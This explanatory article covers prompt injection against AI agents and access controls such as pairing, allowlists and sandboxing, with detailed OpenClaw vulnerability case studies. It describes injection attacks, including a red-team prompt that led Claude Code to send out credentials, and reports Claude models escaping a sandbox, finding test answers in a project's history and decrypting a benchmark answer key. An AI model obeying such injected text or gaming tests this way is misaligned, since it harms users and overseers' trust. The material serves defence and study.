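# Pairing, allowlists and sandboxing as access controls for personal AI assistants and coding agents

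## How prompt injection turns an agent's permissions against its user

Pairing, allowlists and sandboxing are access controls for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for someone by operating other software. A personal assistant is an agent that receives messages through chat apps and acts on its owner's files, accounts and devices. One example is OpenClaw, which runs on its owner's computer and takes messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. A coding agent reads and edits a software project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that operate a computer directly. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples.

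Personal AI assistants and coding agents can do things that used to require a person at a keyboard, and both take direction from text. An attacker can therefore try to steer one by writing to it or by leaving text where it will read it. The attacker needs no password because the agent is already logged in. Text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

With pairing, the agent ignores an unknown sender or device until the owner approves its request. An allowlist specifies the senders, commands, tools or network domains the agent accepts, and the software refuses anything else or refers it to a person. A sandbox is a boundary outside the model that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach. These controls limit who can try to fool the model and how much an attacker gains by succeeding, but they don't make the model harder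 to fool.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as run a command, fetch a page or send a message. Even then, the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.

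*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The user's request is added to a prompt that already contains standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the integers that index the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens in reply. If the reply requests a tool call, Codex executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model gives a final answer. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts from the accumulated history.

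Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model requests a test run, then the file named in the error, then the documentation for a package the file uses. After a few rounds, the prompt contains one sentence from the developer and perhaps thousands of lines from elsewhere, some written by strangers, and all of it influences the model's next tool request.

The software that executes the model's request runs with whatever permissions the owner has granted and has no information about why the model made the request. The operating system receives the same command whether the owner wanted a deletion or a stranger's web page suggested it. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, with access to a chat channel, message anyone.

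The main difference between an agent and a chatbot is that a misled agent may send an email before anyone reads its answer, while a misled chatbot only gives its user a bad answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government agencies, notes that agents act without human intervention and inherit the weaknesses of the language models at their core, including prompt injection.

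### Direct and indirect injection

Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing another task. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise defines the attack as one in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants instructions in the conversation.

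Early injections were often blunt orders pasted into a public page. The more effective recent ones look like ordinary business correspondence, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that presented a request for an employee's personal details as routine follow-up from a meeting. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such attacks because catching one requires recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

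Direct prompt injection arrives as the user's own request. The user can be the attacker or the victim. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague and persuaded them to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup tasks, the prompt asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend heavily on what the user appears to want, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, namely a block on the outgoing transfer and credentials stored where the agent could not read them.

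Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", uses the term more narrowly. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls a user's attempts to talk a model out of its rules jailbreaking. The distinction is useful because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as someone else's problem. But the broader usage at least covers the colleague with the pasted prompt, who was not trying to break any rules and had not written the text.

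### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and the visitor's text separately, so that it never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer nothing equivalent, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from everything in the prompt, and nothing in that process treats some text as executable and the rest as inert.

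Developers do label the text by role. Codex assigns a role to each item in its initial prompt, and Bolin lists these from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Many agents add a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. Models are trained to respect this ranking, but the labels are part of the same input as the text they mark, and whether the model follows them depends on what it has learned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

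There is some direct evidence that a model can identify the role of a piece of text by how it sounds, even when the role labels are missing or wrong. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only from the labels. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's.

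In several models, probes found that text written like a user request still registered mostly as coming from the user when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where they found the most.

Those figures describe the models in the experiment, and stronger ones may well follow labels better. But when any model refuses an injected instruction, it may have recognised that the text came from a web page, or it may have matched the wording to attacks in its training data. If it relied on matching, unfamiliar wording could get through. Ye and colleagues think present defences rely mostly on matching, and point to human testers who still break models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

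An injected instruction does not always work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an injection as successful only if the model follows the attacker's instruction in place of the user's task. Researchers are looking for firmer ways to separate content that may authorise an action from content that may not, for instance by having external software decide. David C doubts that anyone will make this separation complete, and would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only reduce the chance that a language model will be confused and the damage that follows.

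### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the agent can access and do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to read the private data and send it out.

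An assistant with full use of an email account has the whole combination in one tool. Anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private correspondence, and the assistant can send mail. Willison's other example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public bug reports that anyone may file, open its user's private projects, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them. It is also easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave. A request to load an image can carry stolen text in its address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

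Theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one of them stops it. According to university lecture slides from UT Austin, the task often requires one of the three. An agent reviewing a stranger's code change has to read untrusted content, but its operator can still run it without access to secrets or with the network switched off. In most of the cases Willison has collected, the vendor fixed the problem by blocking the route through which data could leave.

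The trifecta addresses data theft, but an injected instruction can also do harm without sending data anywhere, such as by making the agent delete a folder. OpenAI uses a more general pairing of a "source", any means of influencing the agent, and a "sink", any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is simple but restrictive, because an assistant that followed it strictly could not read a stranger's email and then update its owner's calendar.

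### Four threats and three questions

An agent's permissions can also work against its user without injection. The most basic threat is a stranger who messages the agent. In the experience of OpenClaw's developers, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

An approved person can misuse the agent too. Everyone who can message an OpenClaw assistant shares its authority to use tools. If everyone at a company can reach one assistant over Slack, any employee can have it use the files and credentials it holds, no matter who put them there. OpenClaw warns that separate conversations help with privacy but still let everyone use the same permissions.

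OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* stresses that hostile content can reach even an assistant that answers only its owner, because the assistant still reads web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs, any of which can carry instructions.

Finally, the model can make mistakes without an attacker involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

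Against these threats, an owner has three questions to settle.

- **Who may speak to the agent?** Pairing and allowlists of senders answer this. On most chat channels, OpenClaw's *Security* explains, the default response to an unknown sender is a pairing code, and the message itself goes unprocessed.
- **What may the agent do without asking?** Allowlists of commands and tools answer this, together with approval prompts, which are requests that a person accept or refuse one action before it happens.
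- **What can its code reach?** The sandbox answers this, along with egress control, a rule on which outside network addresses the code may contact.

These controls do not substitute for one another. Checking who sent a message does not help when the owner asks the assistant to summarise a web page that contains malicious instructions. A sandbox restricts the agent no matter who wrote the instruction, but it does not prevent harmful edits inside the folder it leaves open.

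### Enforced limits and learned resistance

Ordinary software enforces pairing, allowlists and sandboxes. If a sandbox blocks an agent from reading a password file, no wording in the prompt can give the agent access. Anthropic similarly points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround, or an attacker.

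Training, written instructions to the model, and classifiers that look for suspicious text or actions are defences that change what an agent tends to do. They work only some of the time, though they have improved a great deal. In May 2026 OpenClaw's documentation described written instructions to the model as "soft guidance only". By September it recommended choosing a strong model as a meaningful protection in itself, but still advised owners to keep enforced limits around anything they could not accept losing. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in a test the company commissioned. He would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any reviewing model could catch harmful code inside a software package that looks like a normal part of the project. He still prefers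 to keep dangerous data and tools away from the agent.

That preference seems right for anything irreplaceable. A success rate is an average over the attacks in a test, whereas an attacker picks the attack and can keep trying. Enforced limits also fail when the software has a bug or the owner has permitted more than they realised, but someone can find and repair these faults, which nobody can do with a model's one lapse in a thousand.

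Approval prompts belong partly to each kind of control. Software reliably blocks the action until a person answers, but the protection then depends on whether that person is still reading the prompts.

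## OpenClaw: pairing codes and lists of approved senders

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published the free, open-source OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs continuously and can manage email and operate a web browser. Fortune (2026) compared it to a digital employee. The project began as Warelay, was briefly CLAWDIS, and became Clawdbot in January 2026. Later that month Anthropic complained about the name's similarity to Claude, and Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and then, three days later, OpenClaw. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

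Anyone who knows the owner's phone number or the bot's username can write to the assistant, so OpenClaw checks the sender before passing a message to the model. The check happens in the Gateway, the central process that receives messages, applies the owner's policies and starts the agent's work.

### A stranger's first message

Suppose a stranger messages someone's OpenClaw bot on Telegram. The Gateway doesn't find the stranger's account in its list of approved senders, so it creates a pairing request and replies with a code, without passing the message to the model. In an example published by E2B, a company that runs cloud sandboxes for agents, the reply contains the stranger's Telegram user number, the pairing code, and a line telling them to ask the bot's owner for approval.

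The request expires after an hour. If the stranger keeps writing, the Gateway doesn't send another code until the request has expired and a new message opens another. Each channel, OpenClaw's term for a connected chat app, holds at most three pending requests by default, and the Gateway ignores further requests until one expires or the owner deals with it. This limit keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, but it also means a friend may have to wait if three strangers write first.

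The owner reviews pending requests at the command line or on a settings page. Dismissing a request removes it but doesn't block the sender, who can ask again, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI*. When the owner approves a request, the Gateway saves the sender's identifier in a file on the owner's computer and from then on accepts direct messages from that account without further approval. The Gateway combines this file with any senders the owner has listed in the configuration.

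The Gateway stores the identity of an account. On Telegram this must be the numeric user ID, because an entry with a username will not match incoming messages, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*. The restriction is sensible, since one person can give up a Telegram username and another can claim it, while the number stays with the account. The Gateway still can't verify who is holding the phone. Anyone who can edit the saved files can also approve themselves, so OpenClaw treats everyone with write access to the Gateway's settings as a trusted operator.

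OpenClaw lets only a "command owner" change the configuration from a chat and approve dangerous actions. If nobody holds that role yet, approving a sender at the command line also makes that sender the command owner. This usually saves a step, because the first account a new user approves is their own. But a user who approves a friend first may give the friend the power to approve commands on the user's machine. The settings page has a separate checkbox for making a sender the command owner, which seems the better design.

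### What a pairing code proves

OpenClaw specifies an eight-character code of capital letters and digits, excluding the easily confused 0, O, 1 and I. The remaining 24 letters and 8 digits allow 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. Even with three requests pending, a random guess would match one of their codes about once in 370 billion tries.

But a stranger has nowhere to enter a guess. The owner enters the code, over a connection with administrator rights, and the Gateway admits the account that made the request. Somebody who overheard a friend's code would gain nothing from it either, because approving that code admits the friend. So the code works more like a ticket number than a password, helping the owner pick the right request from the list. (The setup code for pairing a phone or another computer with the Gateway is different, because it contains a secret that the owner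 must guard.)

The weak point of pairing is the owner's judgement, because a valid code shows only that the person supplying it can read messages sent to a particular chat account. An attacker could write to the owner, posing as a colleague with a new phone, and supply a genuine code.

OpenClaw lists social engineering, shoulder surfing and network sniffing among the ways to exploit a pairing code while it is valid. It rates the remaining risk as medium and proposes a shorter validity period and an extra confirmation step. A shorter period wouldn't help much against a convincing story, and calling the colleague on their old number would be a better safeguard.

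### Four policies for direct messages

An owner can choose among four policies for direct messages, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes:

- **Pairing:** unknown senders get a code and wait for approval. This is the default on most channels.
- **Allowlist:** the Gateway blocks unknown senders and sends no code, so the owner has to list people in advance.
- **Open:** anyone may write to the agent.
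- **Disabled:** the Gateway ignores all direct messages.

When OpenClaw uses the owner's personal WhatsApp account, the allowlist policy has the advantage of not sending pairing codes to unapproved senders. With pairing switched on, anyone who texts that number for the first time may get a code back and learn that the owner runs OpenClaw. For most setups, OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends giving the assistant its own number and accounts, which the owner can shut off without losing their own.

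The developers made the open policy hard to enable accidentally. The owner has to select it and add a wildcard, an entry that matches everyone, to the list of senders. If the owner selects the open policy but lists only named people, the Gateway admits only those people.

The wildcard also lets everyone on the channel use most of the typed commands that control the assistant, unless the owner keeps a separate list of who may use them. Without that list, OpenClaw applies the list of senders to commands too. The wildcard does not grant the powers reserved for the command owner.

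Some channels have a different default. On ClickClack, a workplace chat app, OpenClaw trusts everyone in the workspace. That may suit a small company whose staff all know one another, but the assistant's security then depends partly on how the company adds and removes accounts.

### Groups and mentions

Approval for direct messages doesn't apply to group chats. A friend the owner has paired with on Telegram can message the assistant privately, but it won't respond to them in a group until the owner authorises them there.

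For each group message, the Gateway first applies the group policy. By default, it accepts only the groups and senders on the owner's allowlists, and an empty list blocks everything. The owner can instead block all group messages or allow them all. If the settings for a chat app are missing, the Gateway falls back to the allowlist rule, so the assistant ignores group messages there.

A message that passes these checks still has to mention the agent. On many channels, replying to one of the agent's earlier messages counts as a mention, but this doesn't help a sender who isn't on the list, because the Gateway checks the list first. The owner can turn off the mention rule for a particular group.

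The mention rule is mainly useful for stopping the assistant from interrupting every conversation. It adds little protection against a hostile member whom the Gateway already accepts, since that person can type the agent's name. OpenClaw recommends choosing how strict to be based on who is in the group. In a private group of family members or colleagues who trust one another, the owner can reasonably let everyone trigger the agent. A group that strangers can join needs a list of permitted senders or at least the mention rule.

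### Whose text reaches the model

Someone who can't trigger the agent may still get their words into its prompt. In a group with the mention rule, the Gateway saves messages that don't mention the agent and supplies recent ones as context when someone mentions it. It can also include quoted messages, thread history and details of forwarded messages. By default, the allowlists don't filter any of this.

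A group might include an owner who is an approved sender and a newcomer who isn't. If the newcomer posts a paragraph containing instructions for the assistant and mentions the assistant, it doesn't respond. If the owner later replies to that paragraph and asks the assistant whether it's accurate, the Gateway confirms that the owner is approved and gives the model both the question and the newcomer's paragraph.

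OpenClaw treats these as two separate settings. *Trigger authorisation* determines who can set the agent to work, and *context visibility* determines what surrounding text the model receives when they do. An owner can limit that text to messages from approved senders, but this would remove the newcomer's paragraph, so the assistant couldn't answer the question. Another setting makes an exception for a message that someone explicitly quotes. The assistant could then answer, but the prompt would again include the instructions.

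No setting lets the assistant read and discuss a stranger's paragraph while guaranteeing that the paragraph won't affect the assistant's later actions. OpenClaw's default favours usefulness, which is reasonable among friends but somewhat too trusting in a public room. If a report shows only that unapproved text reached the model, OpenClaw's developers class it as a suggestion for hardening. They class it as a security flaw only if it shows that the text got past a trust boundary, the line between parties trusted with the same powers and those that are not.

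### The same text as a message and as an email

An attacker might send the assistant a direct message on Telegram, asking it to find the owner's recent invoices and forward them to an outside address. If the attacker isn't on the list of approved senders, the Gateway replies with a pairing code and doesn't pass the message to the model. The attack then fails unless the owner approves the pairing request, no matter how persuasive the message is or which model the owner uses.

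The author then emails the same note to the owner. The next morning the owner asks the assistant, through Telegram, to summarise any new email. The Gateway correctly identifies the owner as the sender of the request. The agent opens the inbox, and the note enters the prompt as the result of a tool call. Pairing worked as designed, but it did not check the author of the email, who was the source of the danger.

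The model may well detect that the note is an attempt at manipulation and report it in the summary. If it doesn't, it can access the invoices and send them. The owner may not realise that the agent would open that message. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out that OpenClaw's users may not know what data the agent will access or disclose while completing a task.

OpenClaw wraps text from emails, web pages and documents in markers that label it as untrusted, but the model may ignore them. A stronger precaution is to have a second agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, read the email and give the main agent a summary. If instructions in the email fool the second agent, it has no tool for forwarding anything. The summary could still pass those instructions to the main agent, but only if they remain after a rewrite that the email's author can't see.

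This arrangement depends on settings that an owner could overlook. OpenClaw lets agents message one another by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair, so a reader agent that has been fooled might message the main agent directly. OpenClaw's automatic Gmail connection gives each email its own conversation, which keeps messages from mixing. But the agent in that conversation keeps all its usual tools and file access, so the separation alone wouldn't protect the invoices.

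### Several people, one agent

An owner may also want to approve other people, such as a partner or business associate. They would share the agent's tools, so approving them is more like lending them a logged-in computer than adding them to a chat. By default, an agent that can send messages can do so across chat apps, so a person approved only on Telegram might be able to have the assistant send messages from the owner's WhatsApp account.

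By default, OpenClaw puts direct messages from all approved senders into one session, the running history that it gives the model, so that an owner can begin a task on one app and continue it on another. OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that if more than one person uses the assistant, "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob". For example, the assistant could mention Alice's plans while answering an ordinary question from Bob.

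Sharing a session also means that an injection from one person's request can affect another's, even if neither person is malicious. If Alice asks the assistant to read a web page with hostile instructions in it, those instructions can still be in the history when Bob asks for something else.

The owner can instead give each sender a separate session on each channel, which OpenClaw recommends for an inbox that several people use. Its security audit, a command that checks the configuration, suggests this change when it detects direct messages from multiple users. Separate sessions keep conversations from mixing accidentally, but they don't fully prevent one person from seeing another's messages. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can use OpenClaw's tools to list, read and search every session in the Gateway, so Bob could ask the assistant to look through Alice's transcript. An owner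 who knows about this access can narrow it.

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. It does not present these controls as protection against a hostile user. People who don't trust one another should have separate Gateways, ideally on different machines or at least under different operating-system accounts. OpenClaw uses the key that identifies a session only to route messages, not to decide what a person may do.

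OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, made it easier for teams to work in shared sessions. An operator can now give teammates named roles that limit what their connections can do. The project describes these roles as guardrails for collaboration and doesn't claim that they isolate users from one another.

The rule is strict, but it matches how the software works. The agent has one set of files, credentials and tools, and a model decides how to use them for whoever is asking. To keep Bob from using Alice's credentials, the software would have to track which person each action was for, and an injected instruction could cause the model to get this wrong. Running two Gateways, one for each person, is clumsier but much easier to reason about.

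### Whether an injection is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers also use the trust-boundary model to decide which security reports require a fix. They close a report without action if it shows only that a prompt injection made the agent misbehave. To qualify as a vulnerability, the attack must also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. For example, an email that persuades the assistant to forward invoices it was already allowed to read and send would not count, but an email that gets it to read a file the sandbox was supposed to block would qualify.

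OpenClaw's developers list both direct and indirect injection among the "documented attack patterns" that affect all agents. They assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model, and they restrict first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act. On that assumption, successful injections are expected, and the software has failed only if one does more damage than the owner's settings allow.

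Requiring evidence of a bypass also has practical benefits. No one can patch a model so that it never follows a malicious instruction, so if every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, OpenClaw and every other agent that reads email would have a permanent list of them. The requirement also helps OpenClaw's maintainers find the reports they can act on among the large volume of AI-generated findings the project already receives from automated scanners.

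The main problem with the position is OpenClaw's default settings. For a single trusted operator, the agent can run commands on the host computer without an approval prompt, and the sandbox is off unless the owner enables it. An attacker who takes over the agent may therefore have no defences to bypass. If the sandbox were on, the attacker would have to defeat it to do the same damage, and the developers would accept the report. So the rule excludes some of the most harmful attacks because the installation had so few defences.

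The owner's responsibility for what the agent may do is a fair defense of the rule when the owner has chosen it deliberately. It's less convincing when the rule is a default, because many people will never have examined it, especially in a product that has tried to make installation easier for newcomers.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found that a single indirect injection could have lasting effects on OpenClaw. In a case it described in February, untrusted content imitated the signals that control the model and caused the agent to use a tool without approval. The attacker's instructions then remained in later prompts, which gave the attacker continuing control.

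Programmers can also fix the causes of some forms of injection. Certain self-hosted models treat particular strings in ordinary text as labels for a new speaker, so text on a web page containing those strings could appear to come from the user or the system. OpenClaw now removes such strings from external content before the model receives it. A report of another gap of this kind would be worth acting on even if it did not show how to bypass a login or sandbox.

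*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues more broadly that injection shouldn't be considered separately from the rest of the system, because injected instructions, excessive permissions, weak isolation and poorly controlled extensions make one another worse. On this view, the injection and the permission cause the harm together, so neither alone is the real fault.

The project's own risk ratings seem to support that objection. OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*, a third-party guide, reports that OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk as critical for direct injection and high for indirect injection. A risk can be critical without being a bug in the code, so the ratings don't contradict the reporting rule. But an owner who follows only the project's vulnerability notices would miss some of the risks that its developers consider most serious.

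The rule is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, as long as nobody treats a closed report as evidence that an assistant is safe. It would be easier to defend if new installations had more protections that attackers needed to bypass.

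## OpenClaw's vulnerability record: identity checks that failed

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw in a program and usually names the version that fixes it. Many of these flaws were in the checks that decide who may use the assistant. An attacker who got past one of these checks didn't need prompt injection, because the assistant treated the attacker's messages as requests from someone the owner had approved.

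### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw. They also mapped each part to the stages of an attack, from first contact to final damage. For representative flaws they compared the code before and after the repair, which reveals exactly what OpenClaw had been checking. Their counts cover two dates:

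| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 | April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on running commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills (add-ons) | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text given to the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
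| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

Just over half the April total involves the Gateway's connections and the chat channels, where OpenClaw has to work out who is contacting it. Not all of those flaws are identity failures. Of the 35 channel advisories in February, 13 concerned sender allowlists, 10 messages whose origin OpenClaw hadn't verified, and 12 leaks or injected content. Suwansathit and colleagues did not break down April's 119 in the same way, so the 13 should not be treated as a share of them.

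The totals also depend on how hard people looked for flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute part of the growth to a wider group of researchers and a better reporting process. AISLE, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws, has advertised itself as the top source of OpenClaw disclosures, so one company's interest can noticeably change the count. The advisories are good evidence of how the checks failed and which mistakes recurred, but not of how many owners attackers reached or whether OpenClaw is less safe than an assistant that fewer people have examined.

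### Names that senders can change

Chat services usually give each account a permanent identifier and a name that the account holder can change. Several of OpenClaw's channel adapters, the code that connects it to chat apps, accepted a match on either.

On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat app, OpenClaw checked the allowlist against users' display names as well as their permanent identifiers. If an owner allowlisted the account with the identifier "alice", any other user could pass the check by taking "alice" as a display name. The developers fixed this by removing the display name comparison.

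The Telegram adapter had the same flaw with usernames, so a stranger who claimed a contact's abandoned username would have gained the contact's access. The developers had written an automated test to confirm that a matching username let a message through. Since the fix, the same test confirms that OpenClaw blocks the message.

Removing usernames could have locked out people whom owners had approved, so the developers added a repair tool that looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. The lookup finds whoever holds the username now, so owners should check the result if a contact may have given theirs up.

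Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all 13 allowlist advisories to changeable names, on channels that also include Google Chat, Discord and Matrix. Each adapter's developer had decided separately which field to rely on, and the researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented every case. A shared check would have caught most of them, and developers would have had to review it only once, but "every case" is probably too strong. The 13 include an advisory about iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the iMessage allowlist flaw listed in GitLab's advisory database was caused instead by approval for private messages counting in groups.

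A permanent identifier also doesn't protect against forged messages. Some chat services deliver messages through a webhook, a web address to which the service sends each new event. Telegram's webhook mode is off by default, but when an owner turned it on without setting a secret, OpenClaw could accept a forged event that named an approved sender. Suwansathit and colleagues found similar failures on several other channels. The fixes for those channels make OpenClaw verify a cryptographic signature on every event.

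### Private approval that counted in groups

GitLab's advisory *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (3 March 2026) describes a flaw in BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects OpenClaw to iMessage. The flaw affected owners who used pairing for direct messages and an allowlist for groups.

Suppose an owner has paired a plumber with the assistant so that the plumber can message it privately to arrange visits. The owner also has a family group chat, where the assistant may answer only the people on a separate list. A relative adds the plumber to the group to discuss a leak, and the plumber asks the assistant a question.

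OpenClaw checked the plumber's account against both the group's list and the file of senders paired for direct messages, and accepted a match in either. He was only in the pairing file, so his message got through even though the owner had never authorised him in the group. OpenClaw should have checked only the group's list and ignored the message. The same error let through his reactions to other people's messages.

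OpenClaw fixed the mismatch in version 2026.2.26, so approval in a private chat no longer passes the group check. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 4.3 out of 10. OpenClaw's developers describe it as an inconsistency in authorisation, not a breach of the boundary between separate users or a way to take over the host computer.

That seems fair for most owners, since the plumber could already give the assistant instructions in private. An owner who deliberately kept the two lists separate would have more reason to object. The iMessage flaw in GitLab's database came from the same confusion, so the mistake affected more than one plugin.

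### Pairing a device

OpenClaw also uses pairing for devices. Device pairing lets a phone, another computer or a control program connect directly to the Gateway, while sender pairing only lets a chat account send messages to the agent.

Some paired devices are "nodes", which give the agent access to their own capabilities. A node might run commands, use its camera or read the owner's contacts at the Gateway's request (Oasis Security, *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, 2026). *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) lists separate pairing controls for nodes, for the web page where an owner manages OpenClaw, and for people who send direct messages.

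Approving the wrong device can be worse than approving the wrong sender. A sender has to get the model to do something, and the model may refuse, but a program connected to the Gateway with administrator rights can read settings and logs directly.

In OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.12, a leaked device setup code could expose long-lived credentials for the Gateway, according to Snyk's *openclaw@2026.2.15 vulnerabilities*. An old screenshot or chat message containing the code could therefore remain dangerous long after the owner had set up the phone.

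OpenClaw also has to keep a record of what the owner approved a device to do. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) records a flaw in which the Gateway correctly identified a paired node but could let it reconnect with broader authority than the owner had intended. The developers fixed this in version 2026.5.27.

### Connections from the same machine

By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Until late February 2026, it applied weaker checks to those connections, on the assumption that they came from the owner's tools.

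But a web browser also runs on that computer. A website's code can use the browser to open certain kinds of connection to other local programs, and such a connection would reach the Gateway from the same machine. In February, Oasis Security showed that a malicious website could take over an OpenClaw assistant this way.

The takeover relied on two exemptions for local connections. The Gateway did not limit wrong password attempts from these connections, and it approved new devices that connected locally without asking the owner. OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours of receiving the report.

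According to GCVE's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the Gateway now checks which website a browser connection comes from and limits failed password attempts from browsers, even on the same machine. It also no longer silently pairs browser programs other than OpenClaw's own control page.

Oasis Security considered the flaw equal to a full compromise of a typical developer's computer. OpenClaw's developers called it "serious, but conditional" in the notice that GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces, because the owner had to open a malicious page and the attacker had to guess the password. Both descriptions are accurate, but the conditions were not very demanding. People often open unfamiliar pages, and without a limit on guesses, a common password offered little protection, though a long random one would have been much safer.

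NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as a failure to restrict login attempts. That is correct but leaves out the automatic pairing, which made an intruder's device trusted once they had guessed the password.

The BlueBubbles plugin relied on the same assumption, accepting incoming events from the same machine even if they lacked the right password. Some owners place a reverse proxy, a program that relays outside traffic, in front of the Gateway. Relayed events then reach the plugin from the owner's computer, so a stranger's forged message could look local.

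In May, three months after the browser flaw, GCVE (2026) recorded another failure involving proxies. A trusted proxy can send the Gateway the identity of the logged-in user. Before version 2026.5.18, other programs on the same computer could forge that information and pose as an operator, since a connection's origin did not establish who was using it.

### Flaws that make injection worse

The identity flaws above let an attacker in without deceiving the model. Other advisories describe flaws that let injected text reach the model by a new route, or let a misled model do more.

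On Slack, a channel's topic and description could enter the system prompt, the part of the input that models should give the highest priority. Anyone who could edit the topic could therefore add text to the system prompt. According to The Hacker News (2026), an outsider who could reach the Gateway could also get text into its log, which the agent might later read while troubleshooting. Eye Security, a company that analysed this flaw, thought the text could influence the agent's reasoning but did not expect "instant takeover". Version 2026.2.13 fixed the log flaw.

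When one OpenClaw agent sent a message to another agent's session, the software stored it as if a user had typed it. An agent misled by a web page could therefore give another agent instructions that appeared to come from a person. The fix records where the message came from and adds a label for the model. The surrounding software can rely on the record, but the label works only if the model pays attention to it.

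Some flaws increased the damage a misled model could do. Snyk lists one that let such a model change settings reserved for the operator. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a combination of flaws that could turn a model's tool request into commands run on the owner's computer. The Gateway let the model choose an address to connect to and sent its login credential there. Anyone with that credential could then change which commands needed approval. The fixes allow only addresses the owner has configured and block changes to the approval rules through that route.

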